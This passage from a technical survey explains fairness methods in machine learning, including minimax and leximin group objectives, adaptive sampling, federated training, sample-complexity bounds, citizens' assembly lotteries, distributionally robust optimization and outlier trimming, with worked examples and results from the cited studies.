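Refitting a model in every round takes a lot of computation. Abernethy and colleagues instead find the group with the highest loss on a comparison set, draw one example from it and adjust the model slightly to fit that example. In the 90/10 example with a step size of 0.1, the prediction moves from 0.10 to 0.28, 0.42 and 0.54. The majority then has the higher loss, so the next step lowers the prediction to 0.43. After that the prediction keeps crossing 0.5, which is why the method returns the average of all its models rather than the last one.

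For convex losses, the training error exceeds the minimax value by an amount that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps. A faster version updates the group weights exponentially and uses all the data in each step, and its gap shrinks as one over the number of steps. On COMPAS, the faster version put all its weight on African-American defendants after a few hundred steps. The game algorithm's weights seemed to be converging to the same values but were still changing after thousands of rounds.

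In most of the researchers' experiments, the methods had similar group losses, so the choice between them depends mainly on how much computation they need and the form of their output. Settings still matter, however. On hospital readmission data, the game algorithm did much worse on new patients than in training when the researchers set its regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting) too low.

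Abernethy and colleagues also offer a softer objective, which minimises a mixture of the average and the highest risk. The algorithm draws an example from the whole population with probability p, and from the worst-off group otherwise. In the 90/10 example, the best prediction stays at 0.5 until p exceeds about 0.56, so a modest p may change nothing.

None of these methods can correct biased labels. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests accurately for every group will reproduce that pattern.

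### Choosing which data to collect

A similar idea applies before training, when a researcher can choose which groups to collect data from. Always sampling the group with the highest current measured error can fail, because a few unusually easy examples may make a hard group's measured error too low. The researcher then stops sampling that group and never corrects the estimate.

In *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021) add to each group's measured error an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks as the group's sample grows. They also require a minimum number of samples from every group. In simulations, their rule converged to the right mix of groups, while the purely greedy rule often got stuck on the wrong one. The theoretical gap shrinks at roughly one over the square root of the sample size, which is close to the best possible rate.

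More data from the worst-off group helps only if the model's accuracy for that group can still improve. On the Adult dataset, the worst-off group was white men, who already made up 63% of the data. Every sampling scheme approached 80.5% accuracy for them, which is about the best a logistic model can do even when trained on them alone. On a set of face photographs, the worst-off group was Asian people, who made up 14% of the data, and adaptive sampling clearly beat both equal sampling and sampling in the data's natural proportions.

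The convergence proof excludes some of these cases because it assumes that the best model for any one group has a higher risk for every other group than for that group. In the 90/10 example, this assumption fails once the minority's noise exceeds 1, because the minority then has a higher risk than the majority under the minority's own best prediction. Abernethy and colleagues object that the assumption often fails in practice.

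Shekhar and colleagues partly address this with a version that favours groups whose accuracy is still rising. In a simulation where the worst-off group could not improve, the other group's accuracy was four points higher with this version, while worst-group accuracy was about the same. Because this version accounts for how much a group can still improve, it is closer in spirit to minimising regret.

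Differentially private training limits how much a model can reveal about any one person by restricting each example's influence and adding noise. Several studies have found that it makes models less fair. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) adjusts both the sampling rate and the limit on influence during training, and reports higher worst-group accuracy than other private methods without a loss of overall accuracy.

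### Overlapping groups

People can belong to several groups at once, such as a sex and a race. Diana and colleagues let groups overlap and add up the weights from each person's groups. In the version with a limit γ, person i has weight 1/n + Σ λₖ/nₖ, where the sum covers every group that includes person i and nₖ is the size of group k. Abernethy and colleagues treat each combination, such as young women, as a separate group.

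Minimax over combinations of attributes protects more people than minimax over overlapping groups. Suppose two sexes and two races form four equally large combinations, with errors of 50%, 10%, 10% and 50%. If the two combinations with 50% error differ in both sex and race, each sex and each race has an error of 30%, so the overlapping-groups approach detects no difference. Minimax over combinations would focus on the two with 50% error. But combinations are smaller, so their measured errors are less reliable.

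### When several organisations hold the data

Federated learning lets organisations such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Each organisation computes an update on its own data and sends the update, but not the data, to a central server. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, adapt minimax training to this setting. Each organisation also sends its average loss for each group, and the server uses these losses to adjust one set of group weights that all the organisations share. With the same starting point and step sizes, the result is identical to training on the pooled data.

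Earlier federated methods protected the worst-off organisation instead, which can leave the worst-off group unprotected. Suppose that in the 90/10 example the minority makes up 5% of one hospital's patients and 15% of another's. Minimax over hospitals then predicts 0.15, which leaves the minority with a risk of 0.72. If the shares were 20% and 80%, it would predict 0.5, the same as minimax over groups. In general, the two objectives have the same solution when some mixture of the organisations' data has the group weights that minimax over groups requires.

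Papadaki and colleagues tested the method with 40 simulated organisations. On a set of clothing images where every organisation held all ten categories, the highest risk for any category was 0.307. This rose to 0.346 when each organisation had its own weights, probably because estimates from so little data are noisy. The theory assumes that members of a group are alike in every organisation, but patients in the same group may differ between hospitals.

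### How much data several groups require

Theorists study minimax training as multi-distribution learning, in which a learner can request samples from any of k populations. The number of samples the learner needs depends on the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible a class of yes/no classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* that about (d + k)/ε² total samples are enough to come within ε of the minimax error, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the known lower bound. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reached almost the same figure at about the same time, with a much slower algorithm.

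Learning each of k groups separately takes about dk/ε² samples. With d = 100, k = 20 and a tolerance of ε = 0.05, that is 800,000 samples, compared with 48,000 for the shared approach, ignoring constants. The reduction depends on choosing which group to sample next as results come in, so it does not apply to a fixed dataset. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) therefore counts rounds of sampling as well as samples.

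The saving can also vanish when the problem is easier. If one classifier in the class is the best for every group and the labels have a limited amount of noise, a single population needs only about d/ε samples. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, show that several populations do not get the same benefit. With labels wrong 25% of the time, the total is at least of the order of

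d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε).

The second term arises because the learner must in effect check its model on every group, and distinguishing an error rate of 25% from 26% takes around 10,000 examples. At that tolerance, if d is below about 100, sharing data between the groups saves almost no examples compared with learning each group separately.

### The objection to random models

The sample bound of (d + k)/ε² also holds only if the learner may output a random choice among models. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding a single model from the class can require dk/ε² samples, as many as learning each group separately.

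Choosing a model at random can hide a serious failure. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example that, for ten groups, uses ten models, each wrong about everyone in one group and right about everyone else. A random choice among them gives every group an expected error of 10%, but whichever model the organisation deploys fails a whole group. Drawing a new model for each decision avoids this, but then two identical applicants can get different answers.

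For squared loss, averaging the models' predictions can replace choosing among the models at random, because it never gives a group a higher risk. Yes/no decisions can't be averaged in this way. Larsen and colleagues prove that, under a standard complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm can always find a near-minimax deterministic classifier, even if the learner knows every group's distribution exactly. The difficulty arises when the same inputs tend to have different labels in different groups.

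If the label probabilities for given inputs are the same in every group, an efficient method exists. For each possible set of inputs, it draws one model at random and permanently adopts that model's answer, so applicants with identical records always get the same decision. The effects of the random draws largely cancel out within each group, although very common inputs need separate treatment. But by the formula of Martinez and colleagues, an unrestricted model would face no conflict between groups under the same condition. The method is therefore mainly useful when the class of models is restricted, for example to linear classifiers.

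## Extending protection to the second worst-off group and beyond

With two groups, requiring a minimax model to be Pareto-optimal determines both groups' errors, if the learner can mix models at random. If two minimax models have the same worst-off group, they can differ only in the other group's error, so one dominates the other. If they have different worst-off groups, mixing them usually lowers the highest error, so they weren't minimax. This argument fails with three groups. In the earlier leximin example, both models leave the worst-off group at 30% error, but each does better than the other for one of the remaining groups.

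Minimax training can break ties between models with the same worst-group error by choosing the one with the lowest average error across the population. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana and colleagues ask why priority for the disadvantaged should end once one group's error is fixed. Leximin applies the same priority at every rank. Its target for the j-th highest group error, γⱼ, is the lowest value that error takes among the models that met all the earlier targets. Minimax stops after the first target, and a designer can stop leximin at any level ℓ up to the number of groups.

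Han and colleagues adopted leximin for the same reason in 2026. With more than two groups, several models can share the highest minimum relative improvement, and some of them may be Pareto-dominated.

### A small error in the first step

Diana and colleagues use a three-group example to show that leximin is unstable. The learner can use either of two models or choose between them at random. The first model has group errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the second has errors of 0.5 + 2a, 0 and 0.5, where a is a small positive number. The table uses a = 0.01.

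| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second | 0.52 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Even mixture | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The lowest possible worst-group error is 0.50, and only the first model reaches it. Any use of the second model raises group 1's error, so exact leximin selects the first model, with ranked errors of 0.50, 0.50 and 0. If the learner overestimates the best worst-group error by 0.01 and accepts anything up to 0.51, it can use the second model up to half the time. The even mixture then has the lowest second-highest error, 0.25, but it raises the third-ranked error from 0 to 0.25. This increase stays about as large however small a is.

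Whether the mixture is a worse outcome is debatable, since group 2 gains exactly what group 3 loses. The problem is that the answer depends on a difference that may be too small to measure. With 1,000 people in group 1, an error rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.016, which is too large to reliably distinguish 0.50 from 0.52.

This affects any algorithm that learns from a sample. Suppose the second model's true error for group 1 were 0.50 instead of 0.52. The even mixture would then be the exact leximin answer. To keep every ranked error within 0.1 of its leximin target, a learner would have to use the second model between 30% and 70% of the time, whereas in the original case it must use that model at most 20% or at least 80% of the time. No choice satisfies both, so a learner that can't tell the two cases apart can't guarantee success. More data would separate these two cases,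 but a smaller a would bring the problem back, and nobody knows a in advance.

Minimax avoids the problem only because its guarantee is limited to the highest error, which stays within 0.02 of the best possible value whichever model the learner picks. Objectives that trade groups off smoothly are also stable here. For example, minimising the sum of squared group errors gives errors of about 0.51, 0.26 and 0.24 in the original case and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 in the other.

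### A definition that tolerates estimation error

Diana and colleagues define approximate leximin by allowing some slack at each step and recomputing the later targets with that slack included. A model is approximately leximin if, for some choice of slacks no larger than α, each of its ranked errors is within the slack plus α of the recomputed target. The more obvious definition, which requires each ranked error to be within α of its exact target γⱼ, is the guarantee that fails above. With slack allowed, both the first model and the even mixture qualify, so a small estimation error no longer disqualifies a model.

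However, the new definition gives a weaker guarantee than exact leximin. A group that would have no errors under exact leximin can have an error of 0.25 under a model that meets the new definition with a tolerance of 0.01. An auditor of such a model therefore can't use the exact leximin errors as a benchmark for every rank.

### From ranked errors to sums

Limiting the second-highest group error can also make training computationally harder. Efficient training usually requires a convex set of allowed models, in which any mixture of two allowed models is also allowed. A limit on the highest error produces a convex set, but a limit on the second-highest error doesn't. For example, if two models have group errors of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), the second-highest error is zero for each model but 0.25 for an even mixture of them.

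Diana and colleagues replace the limit on the j-th highest error with a limit on the total error of every set of j groups. For j = 2, every pair of groups must have a combined error of at most η₂. If the loss is convex and two models meet all these limits, a mixture of them does too. The mixture's error for each group is no higher than the average of the two models' errors, so its total error for any set of groups is no higher than the average of their totals.

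These limits still control the ranked errors, because the j groups with the largest total error are the j groups with the highest errors. Once the earlier steps have fixed the total of the j − 1 highest errors at its minimum, the only way to lower the total of the j highest is to lower the j-th. The two definitions therefore select the same models when there is no tolerance, but Diana and colleagues don't know how the definitions are related when there is one.

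Using sums makes the problem easier to solve but doesn't remove the instability. In the three-group example, the exact limits are 0.50 for single groups, 1.00 for pairs and 1.00 for all three groups. Accepting 0.51 at the first step changes them to 0.51, 0.76 and 1.01. Only the looser definition deals with the large change in the limit for pairs.

### Training one level at a time

The algorithm has one stage per level:

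1. Find the lowest limit η₁ on every single group's error that some model can meet.
2. Keep that limit and find the lowest limit η₂ on the total error of every pair.
3. Continue with sets of three and more, up to level ℓ, while keeping all the earlier limits.

Each stage is a repeated game like the one for minimax. An auditor looks for the limit that the current model exceeds by the most and adds a fixed penalty, which applies equally to every group in the set covered by that limit. The learner then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the penalised loss. In regression, the final model uses the average of the learner's parameters over all rounds.

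With 20 groups there are more than a million sets to consider, but the auditor can do this with at most 20 comparisons. It sorts the groups by error, then checks the highest error, the sum of the two highest, and so on.

For regression with a convex loss, the running time is provably polynomial, but the bound is very loose. With losses of at most 1, a tolerance of 0.05 and moderate values for the other constants, the third stage alone could take about 220 million rounds. For classification, the learner adds random noise to the accumulated penalties and fits an ordinary classifier to them. As with minimax, the proof assumes an exact fit, and the output is a random mixture of classifiers.

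Diana and colleagues also prove that the result generalizes to new data. If every measured group error is within β of its true value for every model in the class, a model with tolerance α at ℓ levels on the sample has tolerance α + 2ℓβ on the population. With five levels and β = 0.01, the tolerance grows by 0.10. At the fifth level, the tolerance applies to the sum of five errors, so the increase averages 0.02 per error. For the version with ranked errors, the tolerance grows by only 2β.

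For a fixed tolerance on the sums, the number of examples required from the smallest group grows with ℓ². Protecting five levels takes about 25 times as many examples as minimax, and small groups usually have the least data.

The paper contains no experiments, so it leaves open how often the instability occurs with real groups, how many rounds the algorithm needs in practice, and whether the lower-ranked groups do noticeably better than under minimax with a tie-break on average error.

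### When the benefits are known

Leximin has a longer history in allocation problems, such as sharing capacity in communication networks. In these problems, the organiser can calculate the benefit, such as hours of supply or the chance of winning a lottery, so there is no sampling error.

*Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi, 2025) studies how to divide electricity when demand exceeds supply. A household's benefit is the share of time it has power. In the paper's example, three households need 2 kilowatts each and the supply is 4 kilowatts. Household 3 has its own line, but household 2's line runs through household 1, so household 2 can have power only when household 1 does.

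Households 2 and 3 can't both have power at once, so the best possible minimum is half the time. Alternating between {1, 2} and {1, 3} gives household 1 power all the time and the other two power half the time. Alternating between {1, 2} and {3} gives all three power half the time. Maximin ranks these schedules equally, but leximin selects the first because the second cuts off household 1 half the time without helping anyone.

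Finding the best schedule can be intractable even when the benefits are known. Deciding whether every household can have power at least half the time is NP-hard, so under a standard assumption, no efficient method solves every case. Hartman and colleagues build on a method from *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024), which replaces the leximin problem with a series of problems that maximise a weighted sum of benefits. For networks without loops, this gives an efficient approximation to any desired accuracy.

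But approximate leximin is a weak guarantee here too. In *Fairly Wired*, a schedule is accurate to within 1% if leximin ranks it at least as high as every other schedule with its benefits scaled to 99%. A schedule that connects households 1 and 2 for 49.6% of the time and household 3 for the rest meets this definition because its lowest benefit is above 49.5%, even though household 1 loses about half its supply.

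### Classrooms for charter schools

In 2014, a large Californian school district asked for a provably fair way to allocate unused classrooms to charter schools. *Leximin Allocations in the Real World* (Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah, 2018) describes a lottery designed for the district, which applies leximin to the schools' chances of success. Each school lists acceptable sites and the number of rooms it needs, and gets either all of them at one site or nothing. For example, suppose a site has four rooms, one school needs three and another needs two, so only one school can fit. Filling the most rooms would always favour the school that needs three. Leximin gives each school a 50% chance, so the expected number of rooms filled falls from 3 to 2.5.

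Kurokawa and colleagues prove that, under the lottery, each of n schools has at least a 1/n chance of being served, no school prefers another's allocation, and no group of schools can all gain by lying about their needs. The lottery is guaranteed to fill at least a quarter of the rooms that another method could fill. In simulations based on the district's data, it averaged at least 98% of the maximum, both for rooms filled and for schools served.

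However, the schools never benefited from it. The district ended the collaboration in April 2015 without giving the researchers a reason. Kurokawa and colleagues report that it had been hard to win support for randomness and that the word "lottery" prompted legal objections, even though many charter schools admit pupils by lottery.

### Citizens' assemblies

Leximin has been more successful in choosing members of citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who deliberate on public policy. Organisers invite a random sample of the public and select the panel from those who volunteer. Quotas make the panel resemble the population in age, education and other respects. Because some groups volunteer more often than others, the quotas usually make it impossible to give every volunteer an equal chance of selection.

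Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, found that a widely used algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. They chose leximin because it raises the lowest chances first. Their method starts with a few valid panels and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then repeatedly adds the panel that would most improve the lottery, until no panel would improve it. The table shows four of the ten assemblies they studied.

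| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, older algorithm | Lowest chance, leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (largest pool) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

Leximin helped many volunteers. In the median assembly, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance of selection under the older algorithm than anyone had under leximin. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation alone had used leximin to select more than 40 panels.

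### Why some organisers moved on

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that leximin raises low chances of selection without limiting high ones, so a volunteer who falsely claims a rare combination of features can become almost certain of a seat.

Suppose a panel of two must include exactly one rural resident and exactly one graduate. The pool has 98 urban graduates, one rural non-graduate, one urban non-graduate and one rural graduate. An urban graduate can only serve with the rural non-graduate, and the other two can only serve with each other. Leximin gives the rural non-graduate a 99% chance of selection and everyone else 1%. If an urban graduate falsely claims to be a rural non-graduate, their chance rises from 1% to about 49%.

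A school gains nothing by lying in the classroom lottery because a false report can only win it rooms it doesn't want or can't use. By contrast, a seat on an assembly is worth the same to a volunteer whatever they report, and their report changes which panels the quotas allow.

Minimising the highest chance instead makes lying less profitable, but it ignores the people at the bottom. In the example, it caps everyone at 50% but allows one urban graduate to have a 50% chance and the other 97 to have none. Baharav and Flanigan therefore propose an objective called Goldilocks, which minimises

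highest chance / average chance + γ × average chance / lowest chance,

where γ sets the priority given to low chances. With γ = 1, each urban graduate gets 0.5%, and the other three volunteers get 50% each. The same lie would still raise an urban graduate's chance to 33%, because hardly anyone has the rare profile. The theoretical protection is much stronger when many volunteers share each profile. On most of the real assemblies that Baharav and Flanigan tested, Goldilocks came close to leximin's lowest chance and to the smallest possible highest chance at once.

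A second problem is that leximin fixes each person's chance of selection but not who serves with whom. If four people compete for two seats, tossing a coin between {A, B} and {C, D} gives everyone a 50% chance, and so does drawing one of the six possible pairs uniformly at random. But under the coin toss, A and C can never serve together. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) note that the usual software for leximin and Goldilocks randomizes over only a few panels, which can create extreme dependencies like this.

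Their alternative draws uniformly from all valid panels, and it worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. The panels tended to have more varied combinations of features and were more likely to meet quotas that the researchers had deliberately left out. People's chances of selection were less equal than under leximin but more equal than under the older algorithm. A second version keeps whatever chances the organiser specifies, including leximin's, and makes the choice of panel as random as those chances allow.

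### Benefits that are not yes or no

In all three applications, a person or school either gets what it needs or doesn't, and the benefit is a probability or a share of time. Leximin is harder to defend when recipients value items on different scales. *When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair* (Lin, Wu and Zhou, 2025) compares leximin with maximising the product of everyone's benefits when the items can't be split. The two rules are equivalent if every item is worth either 0 or 1 to each person. If items can be worth 1 or k, leximin's fairness guarantees shrink towards zero as k grows, while the product rule's guarantees stay strong.

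For example, suppose ten items are worth 1 each to one person and 9 each to another. Leximin gives nine items to the first person and one to the second, so each gets a benefit of 9. The product rule gives them five items each. Group risks in machine learning resemble this case more than the case with yes-or-no values when some groups are much harder to predict than others.

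## Training when group membership is unknown

Minimax and leximin training both require a record of each person's group, which often doesn't exist. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) points out that US rules generally bar creditors from asking applicants about race or sex. A company may also fail to foresee which groups its model will serve badly. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) can instead use a single number, s, the smallest share of the population that a group worth protecting might make up. It then trains the model for the worst case over every group of at least that size, including groups nobody has thought of.

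### Protecting every group above a minimum size

If a group makes up 20% of the population, no type of example can be more than five times as common in the group as in the population. In general, if a group's share of the population is s, this ratio, q, is at most 1/s.

The chi-squared divergence, the population average of (q − 1)², measures how far the group's distribution is from the population's. Since q averages 1, the divergence equals the average of q² minus 1. Since q also never exceeds 1/s, the average of q² is at most 1/s, so the divergence is at most 1/s − 1.

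Chi-squared DRO minimises the highest average loss over all distributions within a chi-squared divergence r of the data. With r = 1/s − 1, these distributions include that of every group making up at least a share s of the data, so no such group's average loss can exceed this maximum.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, state the radius as (1/s − 1)². For a minority this is also valid but looser. With s = 0.1 it is 81 instead of 9, and a ball of radius 81 contains every group with at least 1.2% of the population. (For s above one half the squared radius is too small, but the smallest of several separate groups is never that large.)

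Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the fraction s with the highest losses, gives a tighter bound, because no group of that size or larger can have a higher average loss. The table applies both methods to ten made-up losses with s = 0.2 and shows the weight each loss gets.

| Loss | Ordinary training | CVaR | Chi-squared, r = 4 | Chi-squared, r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 10% | 50% | 67% | 100% |
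| 0.8 | 10% | 50% | 19% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0 | 11% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 0 | 3% | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 10% each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Weighted average** | 0.50 | 1.40 | 1.57 | 2.00 |

Any group of two or more of these ten people has an average loss of at most 1.40. With a squared radius of 16, the worst-case weighting can fall entirely on one person.

Searching over every distribution in the ball would be slow, but the worst case also has a simpler form, called the dual. It is the lowest value, over all thresholds η, of

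√(1 + r) × √(average of (ℓ − η)₊²) + η,

where ℓ is an example's loss and (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which it exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't. With r = 1/s − 1, the constant in front is 1/√s. In the table's r = 4 column, the best threshold is about 0.33. The six losses below it count for nothing, and the others get weight in proportion to their excess, so the loss of 2.0 gets more than three times the weight of the loss of 0.8. The dual for CVaR is (1/s) × average of (ℓ − η)₊ + η. It doesn't square the excess, so every loss above the threshold gets the same weight.

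Hashimoto and colleagues print the constant as √(2(1/s − 1)² + 1), which is correct for a divergence defined with an extra factor of one half. This error has little effect on training, because they fix η, minimise the average of (ℓ − η)₊² and then try other values of η. The constant only affects which η looks best.

In the 90/10 example with s = 0.1, both methods predict 0.5, the minimax answer, without knowing who belongs to the minority. This works because everyone within a group has the same loss, but the result also depends on s. If the designer guesses s = 0.3, CVaR averages the minority's loss with that of twice as many majority members, and the prediction falls to 0.33.

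### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues were also concerned with what happens over time. People who get poor service may stop using it, and then they are missing from the data that the company uses to train the next model. In their model of this process, group k has λₖ expected users in a given round. A fraction ν(Rₖ) of them stay, which is smaller the higher the group's risk Rₖ, and bₖ new users arrive:

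λₖ ← λₖν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

The company then retrains on whoever is there.

Suppose two equally large groups have true values of −1 and 1, and the model predicts one number for everyone under squared loss. In each round, a fraction e^(−R) of each group stays, where R is the group's risk. Ordinary training predicts 0, so both groups have a risk of 1 and stay equal in size. This equilibrium is unstable. If chance raises one group's share to 51%, the prediction moves towards that group, more of its members stay, and its share rises to about 51.1% in the next round. While the lead is small, it grows by around 10% a round. The only other equilibria are predictions of exactly −1 or 1, where the model fits only one group.

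Under absolute loss instead of squared loss, ordinary training predicts the median, which jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the group sizes differ. No retention function can then make the fair equilibrium stable.

Under DRO, by contrast, a group's share provably stays above the chosen minimum if the worst-case risk is low enough in every round. For example, suppose a group supplies 20% of new users, the minimum is 10%, and no group ever keeps more than 90% of its users. The group's share then stays above the minimum as long as the group keeps at least 80% of its users each round. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to check in practice.

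One simulated classification task had two groups of equal size. A single straight boundary classified both groups well, but the best boundary for either group alone was no better than chance for the other. Users left in proportion to their group's error rate, and 1,000 new users joined each group every round. In most runs of ordinary training, one group had shrunk and was losing accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) kept that group's accuracy at about 80%. Even when the minority's share was only 1%, DRO was 75% accurate for that group.

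### The autocomplete study

The same paper tested text autocomplete with human users. The researchers trained simple next-word models on 366,361 tweets from two estimated groups, writers of African-American English and writers of Standard American English. They varied the African-American English share between 10% and 90% and trained one model on each mixture with ordinary training and another with DRO, giving ten systems in total.

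They then recruited 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects using one of the systems, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers assigned the dialects, so a participant who typed African-American English did not necessarily speak it.

The researchers simulated the long-run dynamics rather than observing users over several rounds. They estimated satisfaction and retention for each mixture from the survey answers and put those estimates into their model. In the simulation, DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while the majority's figures fell slightly.

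Under DRO, the minority was even more satisfied than the majority. Participants' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the training loss did not quite measure what they wanted. The study is fair evidence that DRO can improve people's experience of a service in a minority dialect, but weaker evidence about retention, because participants could say they would keep using the system without having to do so.

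### Outliers that look like a minority

A high loss can mean that a model neglects someone's group or that the record is wrong. Suppose that in the 90/10 example, typing errors have turned 1% of the values from 0 into −20. Ordinary training now predicts −0.1, and the minority's risk is 1.21. CVaR with s = 0.1 is meant to protect the minority, but it puts more weight on the errors because their losses are large. It predicts −1.1, which raises the minority's risk to 4.41.

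Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested whether this happens with real data. On the COMPAS arrest records, both CVaR and chi-squared DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. They then repeatedly trained an ordinary model and deleted the 200 examples it fitted worst, until they had removed 1,000 of 5,049. On the remaining data, DRO was stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO deteriorated again, while ordinary training barely changed. The deleted examples may have included correct records of unusual people, but the label flipping shows directly that mislabelling harms DRO.

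Their remedy discards the small fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. In the example with typing errors, ε = 0.01 removes the errors and restores the prediction of 0.5. But in the original 90/10 example, ε = 0.1 would discard the whole minority, and the model would predict 0, which is worse for the minority than ordinary training. The method therefore depends on errors being rarer than members of the groups it should protect, or having higher losses.

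The table gives accuracy for the worst-served group in the experiments. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, and the CivilComments task was to detect toxic online comments.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with trimming | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
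| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

Trimming helped in every case, though several differences were smaller than the margins of error. On CelebA, even plain CVaR raised accuracy by 12 points for the worst-served group but lowered average accuracy by the same amount. The trimmed methods worked best there with s at about 0.25, which is far from the value that guarantees protection, because the smallest group had only 0.8% of the data.

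Results also depend heavily on the set-up. On CivilComments, *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 83.5% for CVaR but a worst-group accuracy of 23.0%.

Random mislabelling may be easier to handle than these results suggest. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) mislabelled 10% or 20% of a set of small photographs and still got better results from upweighting high-loss examples than from upweighting random ones. The paper suggests this is because a mislabelled example's loss varies erratically during training, while a minority example's stays high. This difference would not help if the errors were systematic, for example if police records were wrong more often for one group.

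Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that CVaR and chi-squared DRO are poor starting points for handling bad data because they amplify extreme examples by design. They instead measure the distance between data distributions by how far examples would have to move, and prove that the error in the worst-case loss grows only with the square root of the corrupted fraction. However, their objective amounts to average loss plus a penalty on the size of the model's weights, so it provides no guarantee that covers every group above a minimum size.

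Trimming is also used in medical prediction. Models of survival time often use a loss that compares each patient with everyone still at risk when that patient dies, so one patient's loss depends on which others are in the data. In *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) handle this by learning two sets of weights together, one to reduce the influence of suspected outliers and one to emphasise the worst-served of the remaining patients. They report large gains for the worst-served groups on two standard datasets, and stable training where an earlier DRO method was unstable.

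### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

For yes/no decisions there is a deeper problem. If each decision counts as 0 when right and 1 when wrong, the worst-served fraction s consists of mistakes for as long as there are mistakes to fill it. CVaR is therefore

min(1, error rate / s).

With s = 0.2, a model with a 10% error rate has a CVaR of 0.5, and one with a 5% error rate has a CVaR of 0.25. The model with the lowest error rate always has the lowest CVaR. Hu, Niu and colleagues proved the same for chi-squared DRO and a wide range of similar methods in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016).

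The robust criterion therefore doesn't depend on who bears the errors. Suppose one model is wrong about everyone in a minority of 10% and right about everyone else, while another spreads the same number of errors evenly across the population. With s = 0.1, both have a CVaR of 1.

The equivalence weakens when training uses a smooth substitute such as log-loss. Hu and colleagues show that with unlimited data and no restriction on the class of models, DRO still leads to the same decisions as ordinary training. With a restricted class, a DRO solution also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large mistakes more. The steeper loss can change decisions, as it did on CelebA, but the change is not guaranteed to help a neglected group, and the steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers.

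Their remedy considers only reweightings of whole groups, as group DRO does, so it works only if the user can define the groups. They tested it on the Adult income data, with the two income classes as groups. Under the worst shift in class sizes that their limit allowed, the error rate was 30.4% for both ordinary training and DRO without groups, but 19.1% for the version with groups. Using groups raised the ordinary error rate from 15.3% to 18.7%.

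*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) avoids the equivalence without using group labels, by choosing among several models at random. If five models are each 90% accurate and no two get the same example wrong, any one of them has a CVaR of 1 at s = 0.1. Choosing one of the five at random for each decision keeps everyone's error probability at or below 20%, so CVaR falls to 0.2 while average accuracy stays at 90%. The paper's algorithm builds such a set by training each new model on the examples that the earlier ones get wrong. The earlier objection to drawing one model at random and keeping it also applies here.

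### Looking for errors that share a pattern

Lahoti and colleagues restrict the worst case in another way, by requiring the badly served examples to have something in common. In their method, adversarially reweighted learning, a second model called the adversary assigns the weights. It sees each example's inputs x and label y and produces a score f(x, y) between 0 and 1. The example's weight is then

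1 + n × f(x, y) / (sum of all n scores),

so every example keeps some influence. The adversary adjusts its scores to raise the weighted loss, and the main model adjusts its predictions to lower it.

A simple adversary can upweight a region of the data, such as people with low savings who repaid their loans, but not scattered individuals. In the experiments, a linear adversary worked best. A more flexible adversary could upweight smaller groups, but it could also start to upweight individual outliers.

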